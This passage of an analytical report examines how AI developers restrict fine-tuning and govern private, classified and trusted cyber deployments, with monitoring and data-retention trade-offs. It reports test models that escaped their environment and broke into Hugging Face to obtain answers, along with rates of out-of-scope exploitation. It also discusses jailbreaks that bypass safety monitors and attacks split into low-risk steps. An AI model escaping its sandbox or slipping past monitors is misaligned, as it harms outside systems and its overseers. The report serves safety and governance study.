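*Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* explains that Google ended fine-tuning on its developer API in May 2025, when it retired the last model there that could be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning continued on Google's cloud platform. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google Cloud also uses that model in its example of an ordinary fine-tuning job. Google's newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, became generally available on 13 October 2026, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise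 Agent Platform release notes* announced it without mentioning fine-tuning. Google may have excluded the model from fine-tuning, or may add support later.

| Service | Models open to fine-tuning | Newer models without it | Documented safety checks on fine-tuning | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini after 23 October 2026, for active existing customers | GPT-5 and GPT-6 families | Test of the finished model | None |
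| Claude on Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 5.5 models and Fable 5.1 | None in AWS's guide | None |
| Google's developer API | None after May 2025 | All | Does not apply | Google retired the last supported model |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, among others | Unclear for Gemini 4 Argon | None in the guide; an optional test measures quality | None |
| Microsoft Azure, 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 | Not stated | Screening of the data and test of the model | Does not apply |

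A guide that describes no safety check is weak evidence that none exists. AWS and Google may run checks that they document elsewhere or do not publish.

### Safety, cost or product choice

Customers mostly cannot fine-tune the most capable models. None of the companies gives safety as the reason in its fine-tuning documents, and several details fit that explanation badly.

OpenAI may simply have no longer wanted to maintain its fine-tuning service. In June 2026 it also announced the end of three other developer products: Agent Builder, its Evals platform and its reusable prompts. If it were worried mainly about dangerous capabilities, it would have little reason to stop customers fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than the models it now sells. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer guessed that the company was short of computing power, but OpenAI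 has not confirmed this.

Google's case is clearer, because it stopped offering fine-tuning through one service but continued it through another, which would make little sense as a safety measure. It also wrote that it planned to bring the feature back. In September 2026, while OpenAI was winding down its fine-tuning service, Google Cloud made reinforcement fine-tuning easier to use by adding it to its web console.

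Anthropic has come closest to stating a safety reason, in its ASL-3 footnote on unmoderated fine-tuning by untrusted users. But the footnote does not rule out fine-tuning that is moderated or done by trusted users, so it does not explain why Bedrock offers fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku. Cost or low demand could explain that equally well.

For now, customers cannot fine-tune OpenAI's newest models through its public service, whatever the company's reason. The reason matters more for predicting whether this will change. A company that dropped fine-tuning to save money could restore it when computing power became cheaper, without breaking any safety commitment.

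### Withholding, vetting, testing and filtering

Withholding fine-tuning is the simplest protection and needs no access to customer data. Customers may also lose less than they expect. Google Cloud recommends trying better instructions first, and our insurer might get good results from a strong model by describing its categories in the prompt. Customers who do need fine-tuning can use models with public weights, such as Llama. These are usually less capable, but the developer has even less control over them.

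Vetting customers addresses bad intent but not the accidents in Qi and colleagues' experiments, which could happen to a hospital as easily as to a criminal. A developer can also do the extra training itself and vet only the users. Google does this with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version it has trained further for cybersecurity and offers only to approved customers. Developers also check identities in other trusted access programmes, which give verified users capabilities or reduced refusals that others do not get. Doing the training itself spares the developer from inspecting a customer's training file, but it cannot help a firm that needs the model to learn from the firm's own records.

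Testing the finished model is better suited to catching accidents, but its value depends on what the operator tests for. None of OpenAI's 13 categories names biological weapons or hacking. The closest is probably "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts, such as OpenAI's example of shoplifting. Microsoft's four categories are even narrower. A model that had become much better at finding software flaws could pass both companies' tests without anyone learning that it had crossed a capability threshold.

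Small tests are also unreliable. If an operator asks 30 questions in a category, as Qi and colleagues did, and accepts at most one harmful answer, a model that answers 10% of such questions harmfully would pass about 18% of the time (0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.18). More questions would help, but would raise the cost of each job. Inconsistent results can also hurt honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained on the same data, with the same settings, had passed OpenAI's test before and now failed it. Someone replied on the forum that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

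Testing is even less reliable against a deliberate attacker. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of their standard harmful instructions, but to 63.3% of them under conditions that an ordinary test would not include. An operator that relied on the standard result would have considered the model nearly as safe as the original.

Request-level safeguards outside the model avoid this problem because a separate classifier checks the text, whether or not fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. Azure's content filters work this way on deployed models. They still have the limits of any request-level safeguard, especially for malware, one of the categories where refusals weakened most in the 2023 experiments. Customers who are allowed to loosen the filters, or who hold the weights, can also remove some or all of this protection.

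If a developer opened its strongest models to fine-tuning, an outside classifier would probably be the most important protection, and a larger test of the finished model would help catch accidents. Neither requires an employee to read the customer's training data. Screening that data would still be worthwhile for finding obvious abuse, but human review of confidential files is hard to justify when the developer can learn so little about the resulting model from a clean file.

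## 2025 and 2026: partner clouds, customer premises and classified networks

In a private deployment, the model runs on machines that the developer does not operate. The arrangement determines how much control the developer loses.

In a partner's cloud, another company owns the machines, but the developer may still run its own classifiers and replace the model at any time. A dedicated government cloud is similar, except that only people with a security clearance may work on it. Some customers put a server in their own building, and that server may be connected to the internet or air-gapped. The developer has the least control when it gives the customer the weights.

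Private deployment also adds the risk of weight theft, because every new site that holds the weights is another place they can be stolen from. Someone who steals them can run the model anywhere, remove its safeguards, and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall.

### OpenAI's agreement with the US defence department

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide its models on classified networks of the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War. When OpenAI announced the deal, Tom's Hardware reported that the two sides had apparently not yet signed a formal contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three conditions that would keep the company involved after deployment.

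The models would run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those inside a drone). OpenAI would run its own "safety stack", including classifiers it could update, and would keep full discretion over it. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, it is close to an ordinary API. OpenAI could tighten a classifier soon after learning of a new jailbreak, without waiting for the customer to install anything.

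However, the contract clauses that OpenAI published include none of these conditions. They allow "all lawful purposes" and restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons, but do not mention the cloud, classifiers or OpenAI's staff. The conditions may well be elsewhere in the contract. For now, outsiders can rely only on OpenAI's statements about them, and cannot tell whether the department could later insist on changes.

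OpenAI also does not explain whether the system stores prompts, who may read them, or whether any record leaves the classified network. These details matter because a classifier is poorly suited to enforcing one of OpenAI's main limits, the ban on mass surveillance of Americans. An analyst might ask the model to match a list of names against location records, which could be lawful if the people are foreign suspects and unlawful if they are Americans. The prompt may not reveal which they are. A cleared researcher who could read earlier requests and question the analyst would be much more likely to find out, but it is unclear whether being "in the loop" includes either.

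OpenAI argues that a cloud-only deployment cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on an edge device. This is persuasive for a drone that must work without a connection, but less so for a system that stays in contact with a data centre.

OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but it does not describe how it would then switch off the model. An update in March added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement.

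### Claude and Gemini on classified networks

Anthropic's models reached classified networks earlier. According to Open's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment*, Anthropic partnered in November 2024 with AWS and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Agencies later used it in classified environments.

Anthropic's usage policy did not allow Claude to be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In early 2026 the defence department demanded access for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which kept it out of new defence contracts. Anthropic sued and wrote in its complaint that the department had previously agreed to both limits.

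In the lawsuit, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no visibility into its technology, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the government had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company added that the department could test the models before deploying them.

Anthropic's claim is plausible. Even on the ordinary version of Bedrock, developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run, and a classified network is harder to enter. But Anthropic also had a reason to state the claim strongly, because a company that cannot reach a model can hardly sabotage it.

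Anthropic could therefore forbid a use but not check whether it was happening. It could presumably refuse to supply the next version of Claude, but the installed version would keep working. Public documents do not show whether classifiers run beside Claude on these networks, or whether Palantir, AWS or the government examines the traffic. Anthropic claimed in 2025 that offline monitoring operated in every environment, so either that claim did not cover classified networks or someone else does the monitoring there.

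The court case was still open in May 2026, when two of three appeals court judges questioned Anthropic's position (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

Google made its own agreement with the department in April 2026, which lets the department use Gemini on classified networks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* adds that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, according to Fortune (2026). A similar protest led Google to give up a military drone project in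 2018, but its leaders did not back down this time.

Google might still operate the filters under such a contract, but the government would have much influence over what they block. Governments have good reasons to want this. For example, a defence laboratory that studies nerve agents needs answers that an ordinary filter would withhold. But public accounts of the deal do not explain who decides which teams get the looser settings, or whether Google learns of the decision.

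### Gemini on the customer's premises

Google also sells Gemini for use in a customer's own building, through Google Distributed Cloud. When Google was preparing the service in 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that businesses could run this way, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support on-premises use of their latest models. Google offers connected and air-gapped versions, and has very different amounts of control over the two.

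For the connected version, the customer buys a server built to Google's exact specification, with eight Nvidia H200 processors, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says that Google continues to manage the software, while the customer's data stays on the premises. The model runs under confidential computing, in which isolated hardware keeps the machine's operator from reading the data being processed and lets others verify the hardware's state remotely. This protects the customer's prompts and should also stop the customer's own technicians from copying the weights.

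The server must stay in regular contact with Google so that Google can verify its software. According to Google Cloud, if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until contact resumes. Google presents this as a security measure, and a stolen server would stop working within the hour, provided the hardware protections held. Google could probably also withdraw a model by refusing to renew contact.

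This check lets Google confirm that the right software is running, but not see what people ask it. Google also receives some operating statistics, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). Google's guide to how the service works does not mention classifiers or abuse monitoring. Google can therefore stop the model on this server more easily than Anthropic can stop Claude in a government cloud, even though the server is in the customer's building.

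Google cannot rely on regular contact with the air-gapped version, so it protects it through staff and contract terms. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* allow customers to use the main Gemini service only on systems that Google operates. Customers call the model through an API and may not download any part of it. Google's staff or contractors would therefore presumably run the system on the customer's site, though the terms do not state what these workers may see.

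Customers must limit access to the models to a reasonable number of people who need it to maintain the system. They must also keep access logs, restrict external storage devices, lock and monitor the rooms, and track who has custody of the hardware. If someone gains improper access, the customer must tell Google promptly. Google may suspend use of the models if the customer breaks these rules, and the customer must delete the models when the contract ends. These are sensible precautions against theft, but the terms describe no technical barrier like the one on the connected server for an insider who copied the weights unnoticed.

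The terms are looser about how people use the model. Where a service permits it, customers can turn off or change the safety filters, or have Google do so, and are then solely responsible for the results. If a customer fine-tunes a Google model on the system, Google needs permission to access the finished model. Without it, Google could not run the kind of safety test that OpenAI runs on its own service.

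Updates also reach air-gapped systems more slowly. Customers who operate the system themselves must install each new version of Google's software within 30 days of being notified. Google sets no such deadline for Gemini, which Google's own operators maintain, but someone still has to carry each update to the system. Anthropic's safety argument for ASL-3 relied on fixing a public jailbreak within days, but the same jailbreak might work for weeks on an air-gapped system.

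The customer can at least monitor its own users. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a tool that logs every call to a model, mainly so that regulated customers can audit their systems. Google also makes a smaller air-gapped appliance for use in the field, which logs access to the system. Google Cloud says staff transfer this log by hand to the customer's main air-gapped system when they can connect the two. Google does not describe sending either log to itself.

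### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The closest documented case of a developer handing over its weights is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI said that it would work with Microsoft on the installation, and that researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the model. By August, after Venado had moved to a classified network, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was running on the machine's own processors. The laboratory planned to use Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

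The weights must therefore be on a government computer in some form. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory said whether the laboratory's staff could copy them, or whether OpenAI or Microsoft employees operated the model. They did not mention classifiers, logs, or any way to withdraw the model. OpenAI's usual safeguards would interfere with some of this work, so OpenAI may have loosened them for the laboratory, or the laboratory may have built its own.

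| Deployment | Who runs the classifiers | Whether logs reach the developer | How the developer can withdraw the model | How the weights are protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models for the defence department | OpenAI, by its own account | Not public | By ending the contract; technical means not public | No copies on edge devices; the rest is not public |
| Claude on classified networks | Not public | No, according to Anthropic | No technical means, according to Anthropic | Not public |
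| Gemini on a connected server | Not public | Operating statistics only, as far as Google describes | Probably by refusing to renew contact | Confidential computing |
| Gemini on an air-gapped system | Not clear; the customer may be able to change the filters | Google describes only logs kept on site | Through its operators on site, or by relying on the customer | Limits on access, locked rooms and a ban on downloading |
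| o3 at Los Alamos | Not public | Not public | Not public | A classified network; the rest is not public |

A safeguard described as "not public" may still exist. Governments have reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and some of these systems may have excellent monitoring, but outsiders cannot count undisclosed safeguards as evidence of safety.

### Whether the newest models are held back

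Private deployments often get models later than the public cloud does. Los Alamos announced in late August 2025 that it was running o3, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), Google made Gemini generally available on air-gapped systems the same week. It opened a preview of the connected version in September.

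Google's guide for connected servers lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small and fast model. In April 2026 Sambi announced a preview of the latest Flash models for connected customers with newer Nvidia hardware, and Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* reported that both versions of the product would support Gemini 3. By July, Google's public cloud had moved to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which lists the services authorised for secret US defence work, names "Gemini Pro" and "Gemini Flash" without version numbers, so it does not show how old those models are.

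Claude seems to have been an exception, at least at first. When Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced their partnership in November 2024, they offered agencies the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which were then Anthropic's newest. OpenAI does not name the models covered in its account of the defence agreement, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company keeps its strongest models off the department's networks.

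No developer attributes these delays to dangerous capabilities. They could be due to the time it takes to certify hardware and move software onto isolated networks. OpenAI does say that it waited to sign a contract for classified deployment because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". But o3 was already running on a classified network at Los Alamos six months before the defence agreement. OpenAI may have meant only defence contracts, or it may have thought that giving a weaker model to a few laboratories was less risky.

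### Arguments for and against

The best argument for private deployment is that some of these customers know their users far better than any developer could. A government investigates people before giving them a clearance and can prosecute them if they misuse secrets, while an AI company usually knows only a user's email address and payment method. An air-gapped network also keeps out criminals who have stolen an API key, and makes it much harder for an AI agent running on it to attack anything on the internet.

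Secrecy law bars a developer's ordinary staff from reading classified prompts, so requiring the developer to be able to review all traffic would often prevent deployment. An agency might then use a model with public weights, over which the developer has no control. OpenAI also says that the people defending the United States should have the best tools. An agency can log and review its own use, and its inspectors may understand an analyst's request better than an AI company would.

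This local oversight works best against an individual who breaks the agency's rules. It is much weaker when the agency's leaders want the prohibited use, such as mass surveillance, because the people who would have to report it work for them. An outside developer is hardly an ideal check on a government, but it is at least a separate one, and Anthropic's account suggests that some networks lack even this check. OpenAI's cleared researchers could provide part of it if they can read the traffic and are allowed to report to someone outside the department.

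Clearances also do not stop every insider. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied secret NSA files in 2013. The risk of theft grows with the number of sites. If 50 sites each had an independent 1% chance a year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40). The real chance per site is unknown, and could be much lower in a well-guarded laboratory.

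The damage from a theft depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of those that anyone can download. A stolen copy of o3 would help a criminal little once equally good models had public weights, but a stolen copy of the newest model could give a hostile state abilities that it could not get elsewhere. A delay before private deployment is therefore useful even if the developer did not intend it as a safeguard. This also suggests that developers should put their newest models only in clouds where they still run the safeguards, and allow copies on customers' machines once the models are no longer far ahead of public ones. The disadvantage is that air-gapped customers would always have to work with older models.

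## February to September 2026: trusted access for cyber work and its limits on unmonitored use

In February 2026, OpenAI released a model that it thought might help people carry out serious cyberattacks. It knew much less about most of its customers than a government knows about the people who use a model on its classified network. OpenAI began checking the identity of people who did a lot of security work, and gave those who passed more help than it gave others. Two months later, it warned that customers who wanted its most permissive models might not be able to use them without being monitored.

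### Why identity matters for cyber requests

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the new programme, gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the code before releasing it, or may have stolen it and want to attack the company that wrote it. The request and the most useful answer can be the same in both cases. An AI developer that refuses both users leaves the honest programmer with an unfixed flaw.

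GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI built for programming, prompted the programme. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it might remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. As with biology, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one test, it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

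OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides risky requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Low-risk dual use includes teaching and other ordinary security work. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning for weaknesses. Harmful actions include stealing passwords and running malware on someone else's system. The user's identity matters most for high-risk dual use, because penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, do this work routinely.

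OpenAI used the same pair of monitors as for biology, with the slower reasoning model now deciding which of these groups a conversation belonged to. On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower model caught 88.8% of the answers in the two riskier groups, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. The share of false alarms could be quite different in real traffic, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted more of them in order to miss fewer attacks.

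Jailbreaks could also bypass the monitor. Testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took only about 10 hours to develop one that worked on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. Counting flags should make an attacker who needs that many attempts easy to notice, but knowing who the customer is helps when an attacker has a more reliable method and is harder to notice.

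### How OpenAI verifies defenders

At first, anyone who logged in could use the new model's hacking abilities, but people who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that individuals did this with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* adds that a business could request access for a whole team through its OpenAI representative.

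On 14 April OpenAI added higher tiers for people who could show they worked in cyber defence. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme as a whole, but at first it gave the new model only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models could do to verifying who could use their most sensitive abilities.

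OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers worked in May. When a user asks for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, the ordinary version of GPT‑5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site has the flaw. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. If that user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT‑5.5 still declines, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, agrees.

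The example doesn't show who owns the website. OpenAI's rules allow customers to test only systems that they own or have permission to test, but the model would have had no good way to check this from the request, so OpenAI was relying on the customer it had vetted to tell the truth.

By then OpenAI was calling its security products Daybreak and using Trusted Access for Cyber to decide who could use them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, and in August OpenAI split access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue was meant to give most defenders general models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red added models trained specifically for hacking, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

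Blue removed the external classifiers that screen cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model. This helped with ordinary defensive work that the classifiers had blocked by mistake, but it did not change the model's training to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as getting past a login system, with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

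OpenAI has since required a higher tier for reduced refusals on its stronger models. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. The rules OpenAI published by late 2026 were stricter than that plan.

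| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

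The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers find the limits on Blue too strict and say they are at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from models with public weights. There is some evidence for this complaint. In a test of remote attacks, Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Individuals can't normally apply for Red, so an honest researcher who works alone may be limited to Blue.

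### The April warning about unmonitored use

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, it warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that its more permissive models "may come with limitations", especially for "no-visibility uses" such as ZDR. It said this applied particularly to customers using its models through third-party platforms, such as a partner's cloud. The warning was the first sign that OpenAI might restrict ZDR because of a model's capabilities.

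OpenAI wrote that it may know less about the user, the environment or the purpose of a request on a third-party platform. It also argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, and that better visibility into use could help justify giving people riskier abilities. This argument is sensible because a model that refuses less will give more answers that only later review could show to be harmful, and ZDR leaves no records to review.

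The word "may" left OpenAI free to decide case by case, and OpenAI did not publish a list of limits. Its help pages from the GPT-5.5 period said that trusted access was separate from ZDR and did not grant it by default, and OpenAI was still telling customers this in late 2026. A customer therefore needs two approvals, but OpenAI does not forbid having both. Its rules for cyber checks include special measures for ZDR customers, which would be pointless if none of them could use these models.

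Whether a customer can use Daybreak under ZDR also depends on which API it uses. Daybreak is available through OpenAI's Responses API, which can run under ZDR, and its Agents API, which cannot. According to OpenAI, the Agents API keeps the data it needs to resume a task until the customer deletes it. A security team with ZDR in its contract could therefore still leave a record of an agent's work on OpenAI's servers.

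OpenAI at first kept its cyber models off partner clouds, but by late 2026, Bedrock customers with the right approval could use GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber with Red. OpenAI listed no Bedrock version of GPT-6 Cyber, perhaps because it wanted to watch its strongest cyber model more closely, or only because the model was new.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November and rated Critical, is the clearest example of the April warning taking effect. Customers who want to use it under ZDR must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for automatically monitoring data that the customer controls. They can still keep their text private, but they can no longer use this model without cross-request monitoring.

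OpenAI has published no such rule for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party reference page, listed ZDR in September as available on request with OpenAI's prior approval. The page also lists Britain and Canada among the regions where customers can have Astra data stored. OpenAI requires customers who choose those regions to have either ZDR or modified abuse monitoring, which also keeps their text out of its logs. If the page is right about the regions, some customers can use Astra without OpenAI keeping their text.

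Most of them would have Astra's standard safeguards, so it would refuse their advanced hacking requests. Astra with both Daybreak Red and ZDR is riskier. OpenAI does not publicly rule out this combination, but it could deny it to a particular customer when deciding whether to approve Daybreak Red or ZDR, or later declare Astra ineligible for that customer's ZDR contract. Outsiders can't tell how many customers have both.

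### What happens to a suspicious request

Suppose two security firms use GPT-5.6 Cyber, one with ordinary 30-day storage and the other with ZDR. An employee at each firm asks for help scanning thousands of internet addresses for a known flaw.

For the firm with ordinary storage, OpenAI's software adds the request to its record of suspicious activity. If that record passes an unpublished threshold, the firm's requests return errors while OpenAI reviews the activity. OpenAI can then suspend the employee for seven days, or the whole firm if it sends no safety identifiers.

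The ZDR firm faces the same thresholds and suspensions, but OpenAI's software can also block the scanning request immediately, even if the firm has never caused concern before. This extra control exists because OpenAI has no stored text from the firm to review. A reviewer looking at the first firm could read the employee's earlier requests and find that a client had hired the firm to do the scan. For the ZDR firm, the reviewer would have little more than the classifier's results unless the firm shared its own logs.

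The ZDR firm will therefore probably lose more legitimate work to false alarms, which were common on hard cases in OpenAI's February tests. OpenAI says it is still adjusting these checks and that they may occasionally flag legitimate research, though it expects them to affect only a small part of its traffic. It does not publish separate figures for ZDR customers, so a firm cannot know how much work it would lose before choosing ZDR.

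Some of Astra's other safeguards fit ZDR better than others. One set of classifiers monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. These classifiers run during the task and need no stored data. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task simply stops.

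OpenAI also gave its monitors for Astra more context about users it considers high-risk, so that they could assess several conversations together. This is harder under ZDR. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that its safety systems for ZDR customers examined each interaction separately, so this part of Astra's monitoring probably did not cover high-risk users with ZDR when the model came out.

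### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic was more selective about who could use its strongest cyber models. It released Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, to organisations it chose through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the programme grew in June to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then, OpenAI was planning access for thousands of verified individuals.

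Limiting access to 150 organisations lets a developer get to know them fairly well and call them if something looks wrong, but it leaves out many people who need the help, such as volunteers who maintain widely used free software. OpenAI argued in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred to admit people by objective criteria. The difference between the companies later narrowed, since OpenAI also began with small, selected groups for Astra's advanced abilities and for GPT-6 Cyber.

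Anthropic continued to monitor customers after selecting them for access. In June it began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, and Axios reported that the rule covered business customers who wanted Mythos 5 as well as users of the more widely available Fable 5. Selected organisations therefore had to accept the same storage as ordinary business customers. The retention terms for Mythos Preview before June are harder to establish.

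According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, a Discord group that had not been selected also reached Mythos Preview, by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. This may be the same incident as the contractors' stolen API key described earlier. Anthropic had never vetted these people as customers, so stricter customer vetting would not have stopped them.

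### Whether vetting can replace monitoring

The best argument for vetting is that it works even if nobody can recognise a harmful request. OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker could split a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk. Request-level safeguards would probably miss this, but an attacker who is refused an account can't try it. Monitoring is also less informative about vetted security workers, because their authorised work looks so much like an attack. A penetration tester's prompts may not reveal whether the network's owner agreed to the test.

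Vetting is still far from perfect. OpenAI wrote in February that a malicious person might gain trusted access, its identity-checking company could make mistakes, and someone it had banned might return under a new name, so it planned to supplement vetting with monitoring. An employee who passes every check and later decides to sell secrets is even harder for vetting to catch, because there was nothing to find when OpenAI approved the account.

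Someone can also steal an approved user's login. OpenAI has dealt with this mainly by making accounts harder to steal. From June, individuals with access to its most permissive models had to use logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords), and from September all individual Daybreak accounts needed a physical security key. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance, so a stolen API key does not work from anywhere else. None of these measures requires OpenAI to read or store a prompt, so they protect ZDR customers equally well. They fail if the attacker has broken into the customer's network, because the requests then come from a listed address.

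Vetting users offers the least protection against a model that goes beyond its task. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, with their refusals reduced. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the models found flaws in their test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get the answers. The user was OpenAI itself, so stricter vetting is unlikely to have prevented the break-in.

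OpenAI now treats misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model as two risks that need separate safeguards. It has also trained its newer models to stay within their instructions. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In another set of tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside its permitted scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

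This is a large improvement, but a busy security firm might run many tasks. If each of 1,000 tasks had an independent 0.07% chance of going out of scope, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). The real figure could be much lower, since most tasks are less likely than a safety test to lead the model out of scope, and the model stayed in scope in every test that included OpenAI's deployment instructions. It could also be higher if models behave worse in situations that OpenAI did not think to test.

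The customer can do much of the monitoring for this risk. OpenAI advises customers to check each action an agent proposes against what the client has allowed, hold doubtful ones for a person to approve, keep logs, and stop the agent if the review system fails. A firm has strong reason to do this when the agent might damage its own network. It has less reason to report an agent that broke into someone else's network without the owner noticing, and under ZDR OpenAI may have no records that would reveal the break-in.

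ZDR therefore seems reasonable for a vetted customer whose model still refuses advanced hacking requests. It is much harder to defend when the model refuses less, because a dishonest employee or an intruder could use it for months with little to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have concluded that vetting was not enough for their most capable cyber models. But Anthropic's solution in June was to store the text itself, so a bank it had selected for Mythos 5 could use the model only if it let Anthropic keep its prompts for 30 days.

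## June 2026: Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models

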